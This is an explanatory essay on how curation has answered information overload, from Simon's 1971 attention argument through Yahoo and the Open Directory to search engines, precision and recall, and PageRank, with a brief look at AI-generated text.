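# Web Directories, Search Engines and AI-Generated Text: How Curation Has Responded to Information Overload

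## Information overload, curation and search

Information overload means having more relevant material available than a reader can examine. The usual remedy is curation, in which someone uses judgement to select and arrange material so that others need not examine all of it. Librarians, encyclopedia editors and book reviewers all do this. Much of the early curation on the World Wide Web, which dates from 1991, took the form of web directories, lists of websites that human editors chose, described and sorted into categories. Yahoo ran the most successful one. As the web grew from a few dozen sites to millions, users moved to search engines, which index pages automatically and rank them in answer to a query. Since 2022, AI-generated text has also added to the amount of material available. It comes from language models, programs that learn to write from a very large body of existing text.

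The economist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of information overload in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he describes neighbours who bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, one male and one female. The neighbourhood soon became rich in rabbits and poor in lettuce. Simon's point was that an abundance of one thing means a scarcity of whatever it consumes. Information consumes the attention of its recipients, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to decide where that attention goes.

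Simon concluded that recipients bear most of the cost of information. If a memo takes an hour to write and ten minutes to read, and goes to a staff of 600, the writer spends one hour and the readers spend a hundred. Simon suggested to friends that they work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. The result usually alarmed them, but never enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

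Simon's example of how organisations get this wrong was a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. Officials replaced them with much faster line printers. In *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, the educator Mike Caulfield (2018) recounts that nobody seems to have asked whether the people receiving the messages, including the foreign minister, could read what the new printers would produce. Simon argued that a new machine or department saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. *Information and Attention* quotes a passage in which he says it can do this by storing material that others would otherwise have to receive, or by turning its input into something that takes less time to read. Designers should therefore first ask how much information a system will keep away from people.

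The economist Martin Shubik, another member of the 1971 panel, agreed that the best information system need not process the most data, and pointed out that a swindler can do well by burying small shareholders in footnotes they do not understand. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, also on the panel, was warier of discarding information. He argued that attention includes recognising what deserves notice, interpreting it and learning from the response, all of which depend on memory. An organisation that throws out too much of its past therefore loses the means of interpreting what comes next. He wanted some redundancy, so that one bad filter could not remove a relevant fact for everybody.

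Complaints about information overload are much older than computers. The historian Ann Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, quotes the encyclopedist Vincent of Beauvais, who in 1255 complained of "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". In 1545 Conrad Gesner called on kings and princes to act against a harmful abundance of books. By 1685 Adrien Baillet feared that the growing number of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome. All three responded by making more books: Vincent produced a compendium of extracts, Gesner a catalogue of every known work, and Baillet nine volumes of learned opinion on which authors to keep, which completed only half of his project. The same pressure led to alphabetical indexes and dictionaries. Blair finds that people in every period managed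 information by selecting, sorting and storing it.

### Selecting in advance and retrieving on request

There are two basic ways to reduce information overload. People can select in advance what they judge worth having, or a machine can store everything and retrieve what matches a request. The early history of printed reference books shows a drawback of the first approach, which is that readers depend on the selector's judgment and rarely see what was left out. Christianity Today's *Overloaded* (2011), a review of Blair's later book, notes that readers loved these works because somebody had sorted and selected the knowledge for them, and that the learned mistrusted them for the same reason. One scholar of the late seventeenth century took the growing number of dictionaries as a sure sign of the ignorance of the age.

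Curation also takes labour, and on the web it took a great deal. *The Web's Missing Links*, by the historian Thomas Haigh (2007), explains why web users needed help finding pages. Earlier online services such as Lexis, which held legal texts, kept every document in one central store, indexed and labelled by date and source. The web had no central store. Anyone with a connected computer could publish a page without filling out a form or paying a fee, and nothing recorded that the page existed. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had got the system working quickly by setting aside the problem of search. Haigh compares the result to a huge library with no reference librarians and no card catalogue.

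Web directories were catalogues compiled by hand. An editor looked at a website, decided whether to include it, wrote a line or two about it and filed it under a heading. Readers then clicked down through the headings, for example from music to a genre to a single band. Search engines built their indexes automatically. The journalist Danny Sullivan (2001), who edited the trade site Search Engine Watch, described a search engine as having three parts. A crawler, also called a spider, downloads a page, follows its links to other pages and returns every month or two to look for changes. An index stores a copy of what the crawler finds. Ranking software searches the index for matches to a query and puts them in order.

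Web directories listed whole sites, while crawler-based search engines indexed the full text of individual pages. A search within a directory covered only the short descriptions of sites, so a site's owner could rewrite every page without affecting the listing. Someone looking for one sentence deep inside a university's website had a fair chance of finding it with a search engine, but almost none with a directory unless an editor had mentioned the subject.

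Directories and search engines also sorted pages at different times, which the internet writer Clay Shirky (2005), in *Ontology is Overrated*, thought was the deepest difference between them. Directory editors had to settle the categories before any reader arrived, so they had to guess which words readers would use and what they would one day want. Shirky called these tasks mind reading and fortune telling. No cataloguer prepares a heading for pages that contain both "obstreperous" and "Minnesota", but a search engine can assemble that set when someone asks for it. A physical library has a good reason to sort in advance because each book has to stand in one place on a shelf, a constraint that doesn't apply to web pages.

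Shirky argued that categories work where the collection is small and stable, its edges are clear, and both the cataloguers and the users are experts. His best example is the periodic table, and another is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual. The web was close to the opposite on every count. *Background and history*, a textbook account from the Stanford NLP Group, adds that a reader finds a page in a tree of headings only by guessing the same branch as the editor, and that each new branch makes the guess harder. Yahoo's tree passed a thousand headings fairly early on. Hiring more editors would not have helped with this problem and might have made it worse.

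Haigh lists the expenses of retrieval on request as unusual programming skill, powerful servers, fast connections and a staff to keep adjusting the system. The larger weakness was that matching words involves no judgement of quality. Brin and Page argued in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that presented Google, that human-made lists covered popular topics well but were subjective, expensive, slow to improve and no help on obscure subjects, while engines that matched keywords returned too many poor pages. They had seen a major engine answer the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that held a picture and a three-word insult. The page matched the query very well because it contained little else.

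Because directories and search engines had different weaknesses, people in the web's early years expected them to coexist. As Haigh describes it, search engines would find every instance of a rare phrase, and directories would recommend the best pages on a popular subject. The two were still used together in 2001, when Sullivan reported that Yahoo favoured its editors' listings and filled in with Google's results, especially for more obscure queries.

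### Precision and recall

Two measures describe more exactly what each method gives up. *Precision and Recall*, an encyclopedia entry, defines precision as the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall as the fraction of relevant documents in the collection that are retrieved.

If a collection of one million pages contains 100 that are relevant to a reader's question, a narrow search might return 20 pages, 16 of them relevant. Its precision is 16/20, or 80 percent, and its recall is 16/100, or 16 percent. A broader search might return 1,000 pages, including 80 of the relevant ones. Recall rises to 80 percent but precision falls to 8 percent, so the reader has to discard more than eleven pages for each one worth keeping. An editor who knows the field and lists ten relevant pages achieves a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 10 percent.

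Improving either precision or recall usually worsens the other. A system that returned all million pages would have perfect recall but be useless. Accuracy, the share of pages a system classifies correctly, is no substitute, because if only 100 pages were relevant, a system that returned nothing would still be right about 999,900 of the million. According to the Stanford NLP Group's textbook, which measure matters more depends on the user. Paralegals and intelligence analysts want high recall and will tolerate many irrelevant results to get it, while people browsing the web want a good first page of results and don't care about seeing everything relevant.

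If the collection grows tenfold, to ten million pages with 1,000 relevant ones, and the broad search performs as before, it returns 10,000 pages, 800 of them relevant. Precision and recall stay the same, but the reader is still unwilling to look past the first twenty or thirty results. Brin and Page started their design from this problem, because the number of documents in the indexes had grown by orders of magnitude while people's capacity to look at them had not. Brin and Page wanted very high precision in the top few results, even at the expense of recall, and they wanted "relevant" to cover only the very best pages.

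In the same year, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg named two problems of search in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*. A specific question faces the Scarcity Problem, because very few pages hold the answer and they are hard to find. A broad question faces the Abundance Problem, because far more pages are relevant than a person can digest. The word "java", for example, then appeared on more than two million pages. Better matching could not help, since nearly all of these pages already matched well enough. Readers needed a judgement about which pages carried authority, and Kleinberg, like Brin and Page, looked for it in the links that people had already placed on their own pages.

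In the larger collection, the recall of the editor's list of ten falls to 1 percent, which hurts a reader with an unusual question. A reader who wanted ten good pages still has them, but nobody can tell whether they are still the best ten without reading the 900 relevant pages that have appeared since. When a selection is made by hand, growth first adds work for the curators, and readers notice only when the curators fall behind.

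### Filter failure

In a September 2008 talk at the Web 2.0 Expo in New York, later published as *It's Not Information Overload. It's Filter Failure* (2010), Shirky argued that the internet had broken the filters created by the economics of print. A printer had to pay for a whole edition before selling a copy, and lost the money if nobody bought it, so printers also had to decide which books deserved printing. Records, films and television had the same high upfront costs and therefore the same gatekeepers. Publishing on the internet costs almost nothing, which removes the motive for choosing beforehand, so any sorting for quality has to happen after publication. Since the 1500s, literate people have had more books within reach than they could read, so Shirky thought overload could not explain what had changed.

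His evidence was his own email. On some days the amount of spam seemed to have doubled, but when he counted, it had risen by only 25 percent. That small increase had overwhelmed his mixture of software and manual deleting. He said that every such arrangement is temporary, and that the useful question on a bad day is which filter has just stopped working.

Open Access News' *Not information overload but filter failure* (2008) endorsed the idea within weeks, as an answer to people who defended charging for research papers by arguing that prices hold down the volume of reading. Edge's *Information Overload*, an essay that proposes retiring the term, adds that digital filters do not remove anything. Material that one filter passes over remains available to others, whereas a manuscript that every publisher refused in 1950 was usually unavailable to readers.

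One man's inbox is weak evidence, though, and it fits the rival explanation of too much information about as well, since the extra 25 percent made the filter fail. Shirky's distinction is clearest where a filter is easy to enlarge, as software often is. Where people do the filtering by reading, their attention limits how much they can filter, and Simon said that abundant information uses up attention. "Too much information" and "a failed filter" then become hard to tell apart, and Shirky's remedy of redesigning the filter comes down to finding something other than more readers.

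A web directory was a filter of that kind, so the decline of directories is a good test of how much the growth in volume explains by itself. They declined while the web was growing very quickly, and the simplest explanation is that editors could not keep up. But readers who guessed the wrong heading would have got lost even in a fully staffed directory, and search engines were changing in the same years. This leaves open whether growth alone caused the decline, or whether a good enough search engine would have replaced directories even if the web had stopped growing.

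AI-generated text raises the question of whether an abundance of pages will again lead automated tools to replace human selection, as happened with web directories, or give people a reason to return to selections made by someone they trust. Language models make it easier to write a page, much as the web made it easier to publish one, but reading a page in full takes as long as before. Simon's memo might now take a minute to produce, and the staff of 600 would still spend a hundred hours on it. Language models can also read and condense text, which no cheap machine could do in the 1990s.

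## Hand-built directories and the growth of the web, 1991–2000

Tim Berners-Lee left search out of the web's design, but in 1991 he started one of the first lists of its contents at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where he worked. The list grew into the WWW Virtual Library. Volunteers who knew a subject maintained its page of links, often on a computer at their own university, and a central page linked to all the subject pages. This cost almost nothing, but how thorough and current each list was depended on how much time its volunteer had.

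Many people built web directories. *Grass-Roots Cataloging and Classification*, by the library cataloguer David Dodd (1996), compared commercial lists such as Yahoo and Magellan with lists that individual enthusiasts maintained for love. One enthusiast, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, had published an argument for organizing a directory as a tree of headings. The student reasoned that keyword search suits people who already know the right words. A reference librarian can supply those words in a library, but the internet had no one to do this. Someone browsing headings needs only a rough idea of where a thing belongs, so a programmer looking for a C++ compiler would know to try computing first. The student thought the standard library classifications were "a mile wide and an inch deep", and let each volunteer adopt whatever scheme suited the field.

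Yahoo began as a list of this sort. In April 1994 David Filo and Jerry Yang, doctoral students in electrical engineering at Stanford, put a list of their favourite sites on the web and invited visitors to send in more. A year later the list held 36,000 sites and 200,000 people a day consulted it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Oracle of Yahoo Has Internet Surfers Going Gaga* (1995). Filo and Yang received 300 to 400 requests for new listings a day and handled them alone and part-time. Even if each had spent eight hours a day on them, they would have had about three minutes per request.

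Some sites took longer to classify. One explained how to make strawberry Pop-Tarts explode, and Filo and Yang had to decide whether that was humour or food. They listed a dinosaur tooth for sale under collectibles. They dropped the erotica category because so many visitors followed its links that the linked sites kept crashing.

### How a site got into Yahoo

Yahoo became a company in 1995 and hired Srinija Srinivasan as its fifth employee to organize the headings in its directory. She had worked on Cyc, a ten-year project to build a huge database of common-sense knowledge for artificial intelligence, and her title at Yahoo was "Ontological Yahoo".

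A site's owner usually started a listing by finding a fitting category and filling in a form with a title, an address and a short description. An employee whose business card read "surfer" then visited the site. Many surfers had worked in bookshops and libraries, a former member of the team recalls in KQED's *The Way We Were* (2014). Srinija Srinivasan said her team spent its time "deciding what's interesting, what's compelling, what's new" (siliconindia, *Srinija Srinivasan*). Many accepted sites got a line of description, and those the editors thought outstanding in their field got a special symbol.

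The surfer then had to place the site in the tree. Srinivasan gave Dodd four rules for its headings in a 1995 e-mail interview. A heading should be as short and exact as its position allows. Yahoo therefore called a category "Therapy" under Music but "Music Therapy" under Alternative Medicine, where "Therapy" alone would have meant very little. Headings should also use words that people would search for, and they should mean the same thing wherever they recur, as "Indices" did. Where the staff did not know a field, they consulted dictionaries, encyclopedias and human specialists.

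These rules reduced the guessing that Shirky objected to, since a reader who had learned how one branch worked could often predict the next. They also kept Yahoo fairly close to the vocabulary of librarians. Dodd checked 50 of its headings against library subject terms and found 30 of them there, compared with 17 of 50 for a rival, the Whole Internet Catalog.

Many sites belonged in two places. Yahoo kept the category in one branch and linked to it from the others, adding an "@" after the name to show that the link led to a different branch. *Experiments on using Yahoo! categories to describe documents*, a computer science paper, lists the musical *Phantom of the Opera* under Arts > Performing Arts > Theater > Musicals. A reader who started in Music would need a cross-link to reach it.

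Surfers argued longer over what to call categories than over where to put sites. They debated whether sites opposing abortion were "pro-life" or "anti-abortion", and whether to file a country under Burma or Myanmar when its government used one name and other people used the other. In the abstract for *Untangling the Web*, a talk at Stanford, Srinivasan (1996) wondered how far a directory could stay neutral "when the mere act of classification is inherently editorial". She also doubted whether one scheme could serve beginners and experts, or people in different countries, equally well.

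Listings still needed upkeep. When a site moved, closed or changed its subject, its entry stayed the same until somebody at Yahoo noticed. Dead links accumulated, a problem web users called link rot. The search writer Chris Sherman (2000), in *Humans Do It Better*, reports that by 1997 many veteran users thought Yahoo's directory was badly affected.

### Why readers preferred it to early search

In Search Engine Land's 2010 article *Once The Most Powerful Person In Search, Srinija Srinivasan Leaves Yahoo*, Sullivan argued that Yahoo led because early search engines collected pages faster than their designers improved the ranking. AltaVista, Infoseek, Lycos, Excite and similar engines kept adding pages without a method for bringing the useful ones to the top. Yahoo listed far less, but a larger share of it was worth seeing.

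Directories also suited people who wanted to browse a subject. David Strom (1997) pointed out in a newsletter that Infoseek and Lycos had redesigned their front pages to look more like Yahoo's but still did not offer categories of sites. Srinivasan liked to compare Yahoo to a book's table of contents.

PC World's *Directories* describes a search method that depended on categories. A Los Angeles business that needed a sign and knew of one sign maker could search Yahoo for that company's name, then click on the heading it was listed under to find its competitors without having to guess a keyword.

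Dodd compared searching with browsing in 1995 by looking for three particular sites and three subjects. Searching worked best when he knew which site he wanted. Lycos returned 418 documents for the Internet Public Library, and the top five were the right ones. For subjects, he judged that browsing often worked better, especially in Yahoo. A reader looking for quotations could click on Reference, then Quotations, to reach a list. Lycos returned 283 documents for "impressionist painting", while Yahoo had a heading for Impressionism a few clicks down under art history.

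Dodd's results were more mixed than that verdict, though. Yahoo had no heading for the solar system, so the reader had to think to look under "Planets". Six searches are too few to settle much, and Dodd mostly counted the results without grading them.

Yahoo let users search its directory as well as browse it. By the end of 1998, a search that found no relevant listing returned results from the search engine Inktomi, according to Yahoo's annual report to the American securities regulator (*Form 10-K*, 1999).

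### Seventy surfers

The Los Angeles Times reported in April 1995 that the number of Yahoo's listings was doubling every month. Growth did not continue at that rate, which would have taken the list past nine million by December. *Wired* put the directory at about 200,000 sites in 20,000 categories in 1996, and Yahoo told the regulator that it had over 500,000 listings by December of that year. Two years later it had over 1.2 million. The number of categories also grew, to 200,000 according to the South China Morning Post's *Yahoo! Net guide lets your fingers do the walking*.

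According to press accounts, about 70 surfers faced tens of thousands of submissions a week in 1998. If each surfer worked 40 hours a week and the team received 20,000 submissions, a low estimate, it would have had 8.4 minutes for each one, with no time left for upkeep or debates about Burma. With 40,000 submissions, it would have had 4.2 minutes for each. The KQED article gives an undated team size of more than 100, which would allow more than 12 minutes per submission at the lower volume.

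That is enough time for a quick verdict. In 1996 Grimes, whose job was to choose a "cool site" of the day, routinely looked at 200 sites daily, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Arbiters of What's Cool on the Web*. If he worked eight hours, that is 2.4 minutes a site. But Grimes only had to pick one winner, while a surfer had to find the right heading among many thousands and accurately describe each site that was accepted.

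Ben Edelman's *"The Internet Is Becoming a Mall"?* (2002) provides a better check. Edelman, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Center, used directories as a sample of the web to see whether businesses were crowding out the rest of it. He took yearly counts of Yahoo's main categories, partly with his own scripts and partly from old copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. The table adds up the raw counts in his *Yahoo Category Size Over Time*. The third column leaves out Regional and Education because in 1999 Yahoo moved most country listings out of Regional and added individual schools to Education.

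| Year | Listings, all 14 categories | Without Regional and Education | Change in third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 656,000 | 371,000 | |
| 1998 | 1,042,000 | 728,000 | +96% |
| 1999 | 1,343,000 | 950,000 | +31% |
| 2000 | 1,354,000 | 1,269,000 | +34% |
| 2001 | 1,403,000 | 1,317,000 | +4% |
| 2002 | 1,657,000 | 1,562,000 | +19% |

The figure for 1998 is probably too high, since the Society and Culture category grew more than fivefold in a single year, which looks like another reorganisation. Without that category the rise is about 73 percent. Either way, growth slowed sharply after 1998 and nearly stopped between 2000 and 2001. Edelman concluded instead that businesses' share of Yahoo's listings had peaked at 47 percent in 2000 and fallen to 44 percent by 2002. He warned that this held for the web only if directories represented it fairly. That weakness matters less for a question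 about the editors, because the counts measure what they managed to list.

From 1998 to 1999 the full directory gained about 300,000 listings, or 5,800 a week. If the figure of 20,000 submissions a week is right, there were fewer than three net new listings for every 10 submissions, and each net new listing took about 29 minutes of a surfer's time. These figures are rough because Edelman's counts have no exact dates, some submissions were repeats, and surfers also deleted listings and found sites on their own. They do fit the account of Steve Berlin, the first full-time surfer, who told KQED that more sites were missed than got into the directory.

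Staff had to maintain existing listings in the same working hours. Checking 1.2 million listings once a year, at one minute each, takes 20,000 hours, about a seventh of the hours 70 people work in a year. Unlike the time spent on new submissions, this time increases with every site accepted.

Site owners felt the shortage first. In Search Engine Watch's *The Search Engine Report* (1998), the moderator of an advertising discussion list complained that agencies had trouble explaining to clients why Yahoo might never list them. Sullivan recalled that submissions seemed to vanish and that a Yahoo surfer might rewrite an owner's description, which could drop the site from searches for the words the owner cared about. People begged surfers to list their sites, and occasionally somebody suggested regulating Yahoo.

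Berlin believed that Yahoo could add only so many sites each day, however many people it put on the job. If he was right, the web's growth alone would cause any hand-built directory to fall behind. Rich Skrenta and Bob Truel, two engineers at Sun Microsystems, suspected that Yahoo had not put enough people on it. According to Sherman, by 1997 the company was pursuing online shopping and "community" and spending billions on acquisitions while its directory languished.

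### The Open Directory Project

Skrenta and Truel had seen volunteers build good software under the open-source model, in which anyone may use and improve the code. They built a directory the same way and opened it on June 5, 1998, under the name Gnuhoo. After complaints that the name traded on the free-software project GNU, they changed it to Newhoo. Netscape, the browser company, bought it that autumn and renamed it the Open Directory Project. Sherman's article gives its size at four dates, mostly as round minimums. The table's last column gives the number of sites per editor.

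| Date | Editors | Sites | Categories | Sites per editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 200 | 27,000 | 2,000 | 135 |
| Autumn 1998 | 4,500 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 22 |
| April 1999 | 8,000 | 430,000 | 65,000 | 54 |
| Mid-2000 | 22,000 | 1,500,000 | 240,000 | 68 |

(The 2,500 categories look like a slip, since the number would have had to grow 26-fold in about half a year.)

At the end of 1998 Yahoo had about 17,000 listings for each of its 70 surfers. In 2000 the Open Directory had 68 for each of its 22,000 volunteer editors. This comparison overstates the volunteers' advantage, since many may have done little after signing up, and a volunteer does not work 40 hours a week. But if each had given one hour a week, the Open Directory would have had 22,000 hours of labour a week to Yahoo's 2,800. Between April 1999 and mid-2000 the Open Directory added about 16,000 sites a week, or about one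 per editor, which was nearly three times Yahoo's pace in 1998.

Netscape's licence helped recruit those editors. Any website could use the directory's data for free, as long as every page carried a credit that linked to a form for becoming an editor. On April 16, 1999, the search service Lycos announced that it would give the listings priority over results from its own crawler, and its sister service HotBot adopted them too. AltaVista, AOL and dozens of others followed. Each new site that used the data showed the link to more people, and so many applied that the project made its screening stricter. By 2000 it accepted fewer than one application in five.

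At first there was almost no quality control, and editors picked a category and filled it with whatever links they thought best. Later, new editors started with one small category and had to do well there before getting another, while colleagues checked their work and argued over it in private forums. Some editors set their own tests for sites. Steven Kassel, who edited the finance and tax categories, excluded or moved the site of anyone who offered to represent taxpayers without showing a professional licence, a check that a Yahoo surfer with 8.4 minutes could hardly have made.

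The project used a crawler to find dead links. It periodically visited the listed sites and flagged those that seemed to be down, so editors only had to check those. Chris Tolles, the project's marketing director, said this kept dead links below half of one percent. Tolles had a product to promote, and half of one percent of 1.5 million listings is still 7,500 dead links, but the crawler spared editors much of the upkeep that grew with the size of the directory.

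Volunteer editors caused problems that paid staff did not. At a conference in November 1999, a participant said that a business competitor had become an editor and deleted all of her company's listings. Other people made similar accusations online. Editors replied that the project kept logs and removed anyone who favoured their own site, and Sherman found the accusations hard to substantiate.

Some categories also had no editor. Search Engine Watch's *How The Open Directory Works* advised site owners to submit again, or write politely to the editor one level up, if they had waited more than three weeks. It also advised them to check which headings came first on AOL, Netscape and Lycos before choosing where to apply, and warned them not to invent a title beginning with an early letter of the alphabet. Editors decided which sites to include, but the directory listed them alphabetically, so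 such a title could move a site up the list.

### How much of the web anyone covered

Search engines, like a directory of 1.5 million sites, were missing most of the web's hundreds of millions of pages. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles, of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, estimated that the web held at least 320 million indexable pages in December 1997. In February 1999 they used a different method, described in *Accessibility of Information on the Web* (Lawrence and Giles, 1999). They picked 3.6 million internet addresses at random and tested whether a web server answered. One in 269 did. Applied to all 4.3 billion possible addresses, that rate gives 16 million servers.

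Most of these did not matter to readers, including printers, routers, "coming soon" sites and servers that required a password. After sorting them by hand, Lawrence and Giles put the number of public servers at 2.8 million. They then crawled every page on 2,500 of them and found an average of 289 pages per server, which implies a total of about 800 million pages.

The number of pages per site varied widely around the average. A few sites were enormous, and GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages, reportedly had 34 million pages. A sample of 2,500 can easily miss sites that large, so the true total may have been higher.

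They ran 1,050 real queries, most of them from scientists at their institute, on 11 engines. They downloaded the results, kept only pages that still existed and contained all the query words, and calculated each engine's share of all the pages found. Northern Light had the largest share, at 38 percent. It reported an index of 128 million pages, or 16 percent of the estimated 800 million on the web, so they scaled the other engines' shares in proportion. Snap and AltaVista each covered 15.5 percent of the web, Google 7.8 percent and Lycos 2.5 percent. The 11 engines together covered 42 percent.

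Fourteen months earlier, the best engine had covered about a third of the web, and six engines together about 60 percent. Automated indexing was also falling behind the web's growth. Lawrence and Giles thought the reason might be money, because a larger index costs more and slows searches, while a fairly small one already satisfies most queries.

The engines were not especially up to date either. On average, 5.3 percent of the links they returned were dead, ranging from 2.2 percent at HotBot to 14 percent at Lycos. Half of the new pages that matched a query had existed for at least 57 days before any engine found them, and the mean was 186 days. If Tolles's figure was even roughly right, the Open Directory had a smaller share of dead links than any of the 11 engines.

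In *Counting Angels on a Pinhead*, Michael Dahn (2000), a law firm's librarian, begged people to stop repeating that the web had 800 million pages and that the best engine, Northern Light, covered 16 percent of them. Discounting Northern Light's dead links lowers its coverage to 14.4 percent. More important, the 800 million left out everything that people could reach but crawlers could not, such as patent records behind a search form or newspapers that asked readers to register. One study estimated that these pages made up about half of the web. Directory editors could still list such sources, including the patent office's search form, although no crawler of the time could see the records behind it.

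Directories listed sites and search engines indexed pages, so their coverage is not directly comparable. The closest approximation is to divide a directory's listings by the 2.8 million public servers. This gives about 15 percent for the Open Directory, which had 430,000 listings in April 1999, and 43 percent for Yahoo, which had 1.2 million a few months earlier. The best search engine indexed 16 percent of pages.

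This calculation overstates the directories' shares. One server can host thousands of sites, so there were more than 2.8 million sites to list. Netcraft, a company that surveyed web servers by name, counted 4.3 million sites that February, which lowers the shares to 10 and 28 percent, although it counted some sites more than once. The directories also inflated their totals by listing inner pages and putting some sites under several headings.

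The engines' figure may be too low for this purpose, because an engine that indexed a few pages from each of many sites could hold 16 percent of all pages and still reach a much larger share of sites. Lawrence and Giles found that engines were likely to index sites with many links to them and unlikely to index sites with few, but they did not publish a total by site.

These estimates do not show that directories covered more than search engines, or clearly less, even at Yahoo, where the surfers had fallen far behind on submissions. Going by the page estimates, the web grew by a factor of two and a half in the 14 months to February 1999, while Yahoo grew by less than a third between Edelman's counts for 1998 and 1999. Over roughly the next 15 months, the Open Directory grew by a factor of three and a half. Some of the web's apparent growth may come from the change of method, because the 1997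 figure was only a minimum. Even so, it is hard to attribute the directories' decline to the web's growth alone, because the Open Directory's volunteers were keeping up with it.

### The directories ahead

People in the business thought the directories were winning. Sullivan said in 1999 that human-powered directories had won that year, because for the first time more search services took their main results from editors than from crawlers. AltaVista, which had made its name by crawling, added the Open Directory to a redesigned site that autumn, when the project had 16,000 editors, according to *AltaVista launches beta site for revamped portal*. In July 2000 Sherman wrote that the Open Directory was leading a revival that had ended the crawlers' dominance, and thought it a safe bet that the project would thrive.

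That evidence is weaker than it looks. The count of services doesn't show how many searches each one handled, and it counted services separately even when they used the same directory's free data. Brin and Page had already argued that lists made by people could not cover obscure subjects. Sherman himself saw a danger that AOL, which had bought Netscape, was so large that it might lose interest in a volunteer project, and another in the web's continued growth. Tolles told him that if a directory stopped being useful as the web grew, that would be an admission that its model had failed.

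By then Google had published its own edition of the Open Directory, changing only the order of the listings. The ordinary alphabetical list of airlines began with Adria Airways, Slovenia's national carrier, followed by Aer Lingus and Aerocaribe. Google's list began with American, United, Delta and British Airways, because it ranked the sites volunteers had chosen by how many other pages linked to them and how important those pages were. Sergey Brin told Sherman that the directory's information was very useful but "tedious to browse".

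## How link analysis turned people's links into rankings, 1998

PageRank is the score that moved American Airlines above Adria Airways in Google's edition of the Open Directory. A page has a high PageRank when other pages with high PageRanks link to it. Brin and Page devised the score as doctoral students at Stanford. It is a form of link analysis, which ranks pages by the pattern of links among them. Link analysis gave search engines a rough measure of quality, which matching words could not provide. The measure was based on links that people had put on their own pages for their own reasons.

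### Ranking by keywords

A search engine cannot read millions of pages each time somebody types a query, so it prepares an inverted index beforehand. Like the index of a book, this lists every word and where it appears. Google's 1998 prototype, as Brin and Page described it, covered 24 million pages and 14 million different words. For each appearance of a word, it stored the position on the page, the relative size of the type and whether the word had a capital letter, packed into two bytes. To answer the query "vice president", the program fetched the list for each word, kept the pages on both lists, scored them and sorted them by score. It stopped collecting once it had 40,000 matches, so the order of the results mattered far more than their number.

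The standard scoring method, the vector space model, treated the query and the page as two lists of word counts and gave higher scores to pages whose proportions were closer to the query's. The score was the cosine of the angle between the two lists, with a maximum of 1. The three-word insult that a major engine returned for "Bill Clinton" matches the query in two of its three words, so it scores 2/(√2 × √3), or 0.82. A biography of Clinton that used "Bill" 5 times, "Clinton" 20 times, "the" 60 times and 200 other words once each would score 25/(√2 × 65), or 0.27. Ignoring "the", as a sensible system would, raises the biography's score to 0.71, still below the insult's.

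Researchers had developed search methods on collections of scientific papers and news stories, where editors had already rejected the worst material. Brin and Page found that methods that worked on these collections often failed on the web.

Word counts also miss good pages that do not contain the words in the query. When Kleinberg was testing his method, Netscape's home page did not contain the phrase "web browsers", and Microsoft's did not contain the word "Gates". Adjusting the counts could not have brought either page to the top for those queries.

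The third weakness was that a page's owner controlled its words. Owners who wanted visitors stuffed their pages with popular search terms, sometimes in the same colour as the background so that crawlers would index them but readers would not see them. Pages could also carry metadata, which is descriptive text for programs that readers do not see. Brin and Page reported that search engines had largely failed to use it, because people abused any text hidden from readers. Many companies sold this kind of manipulation as a service. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own search page among the top ten results for its own name.

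### Four complaints about human lists

Brin and Page complained that human-made lists were subjective, expensive, slow to improve and no help on obscure subjects. Yahoo's directory was certainly expensive and slow, but a machine did not necessarily do better on every count. In early 1999, new pages were still online for about six months on average before any search engine found them.

In a companion paper, *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), Page, Brin and two colleagues accepted that a page's importance is subjective and depends on the reader's interests, knowledge and attitudes. They argued that a program could still measure relative importance mechanically, by estimating "the human interest and attention devoted to" each page. Simon had called attention scarce, and they proposed to use the traces it left as data.

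The complaint about obscure topics is the strongest. An editor needs about as long to build a heading that ten people will use as one that ten thousand will use, whereas an index of every word covers rare phrases with almost no extra work. But any keyword search engine has that advantage, with or without link analysis. Brin and Page admitted that human lists were effective on popular subjects, where word matching worked badly. PageRank therefore competed with directories on the subjects that directories covered best.

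### PageRank

Scholars often judge a paper partly by how many other papers cite it, and people had already applied the idea to the web by counting the links to a page. A plain count gives a link from Yahoo's front page the same value as a link from a student's home page. PageRank makes a link worth more if the page it sits on has a high score. It also divides each page's influence equally among its links, so a page that links to 500 others gives little to any of them. The formula is:

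PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. A page that nobody links to therefore scores 0.15.

If Yahoo's front page had a score of 100 and contained 50 links, each link would add 0.85 × 100/50, or 1.7, to the score of the page it led to. A link from a page with the minimum score of 0.15 and ten links would add about 0.013. It would take about 133 links from such pages to match the one from Yahoo.

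The definition looks circular, since A's score depends on the scores of other pages, which may depend on A's. The scores can be found by giving every page a score of 1, applying the formula to all of them, and repeating with the new scores until they stop changing. For example, in a web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
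| 1 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 1.425 |
| 2 | 1.361 | 0.575 | 1.064 |
| 3 | 1.054 | 0.729 | 1.217 |
| 12 | 1.164 | 0.644 | 1.193 |
| Final | 1.163 | 0.644 | 1.192 |

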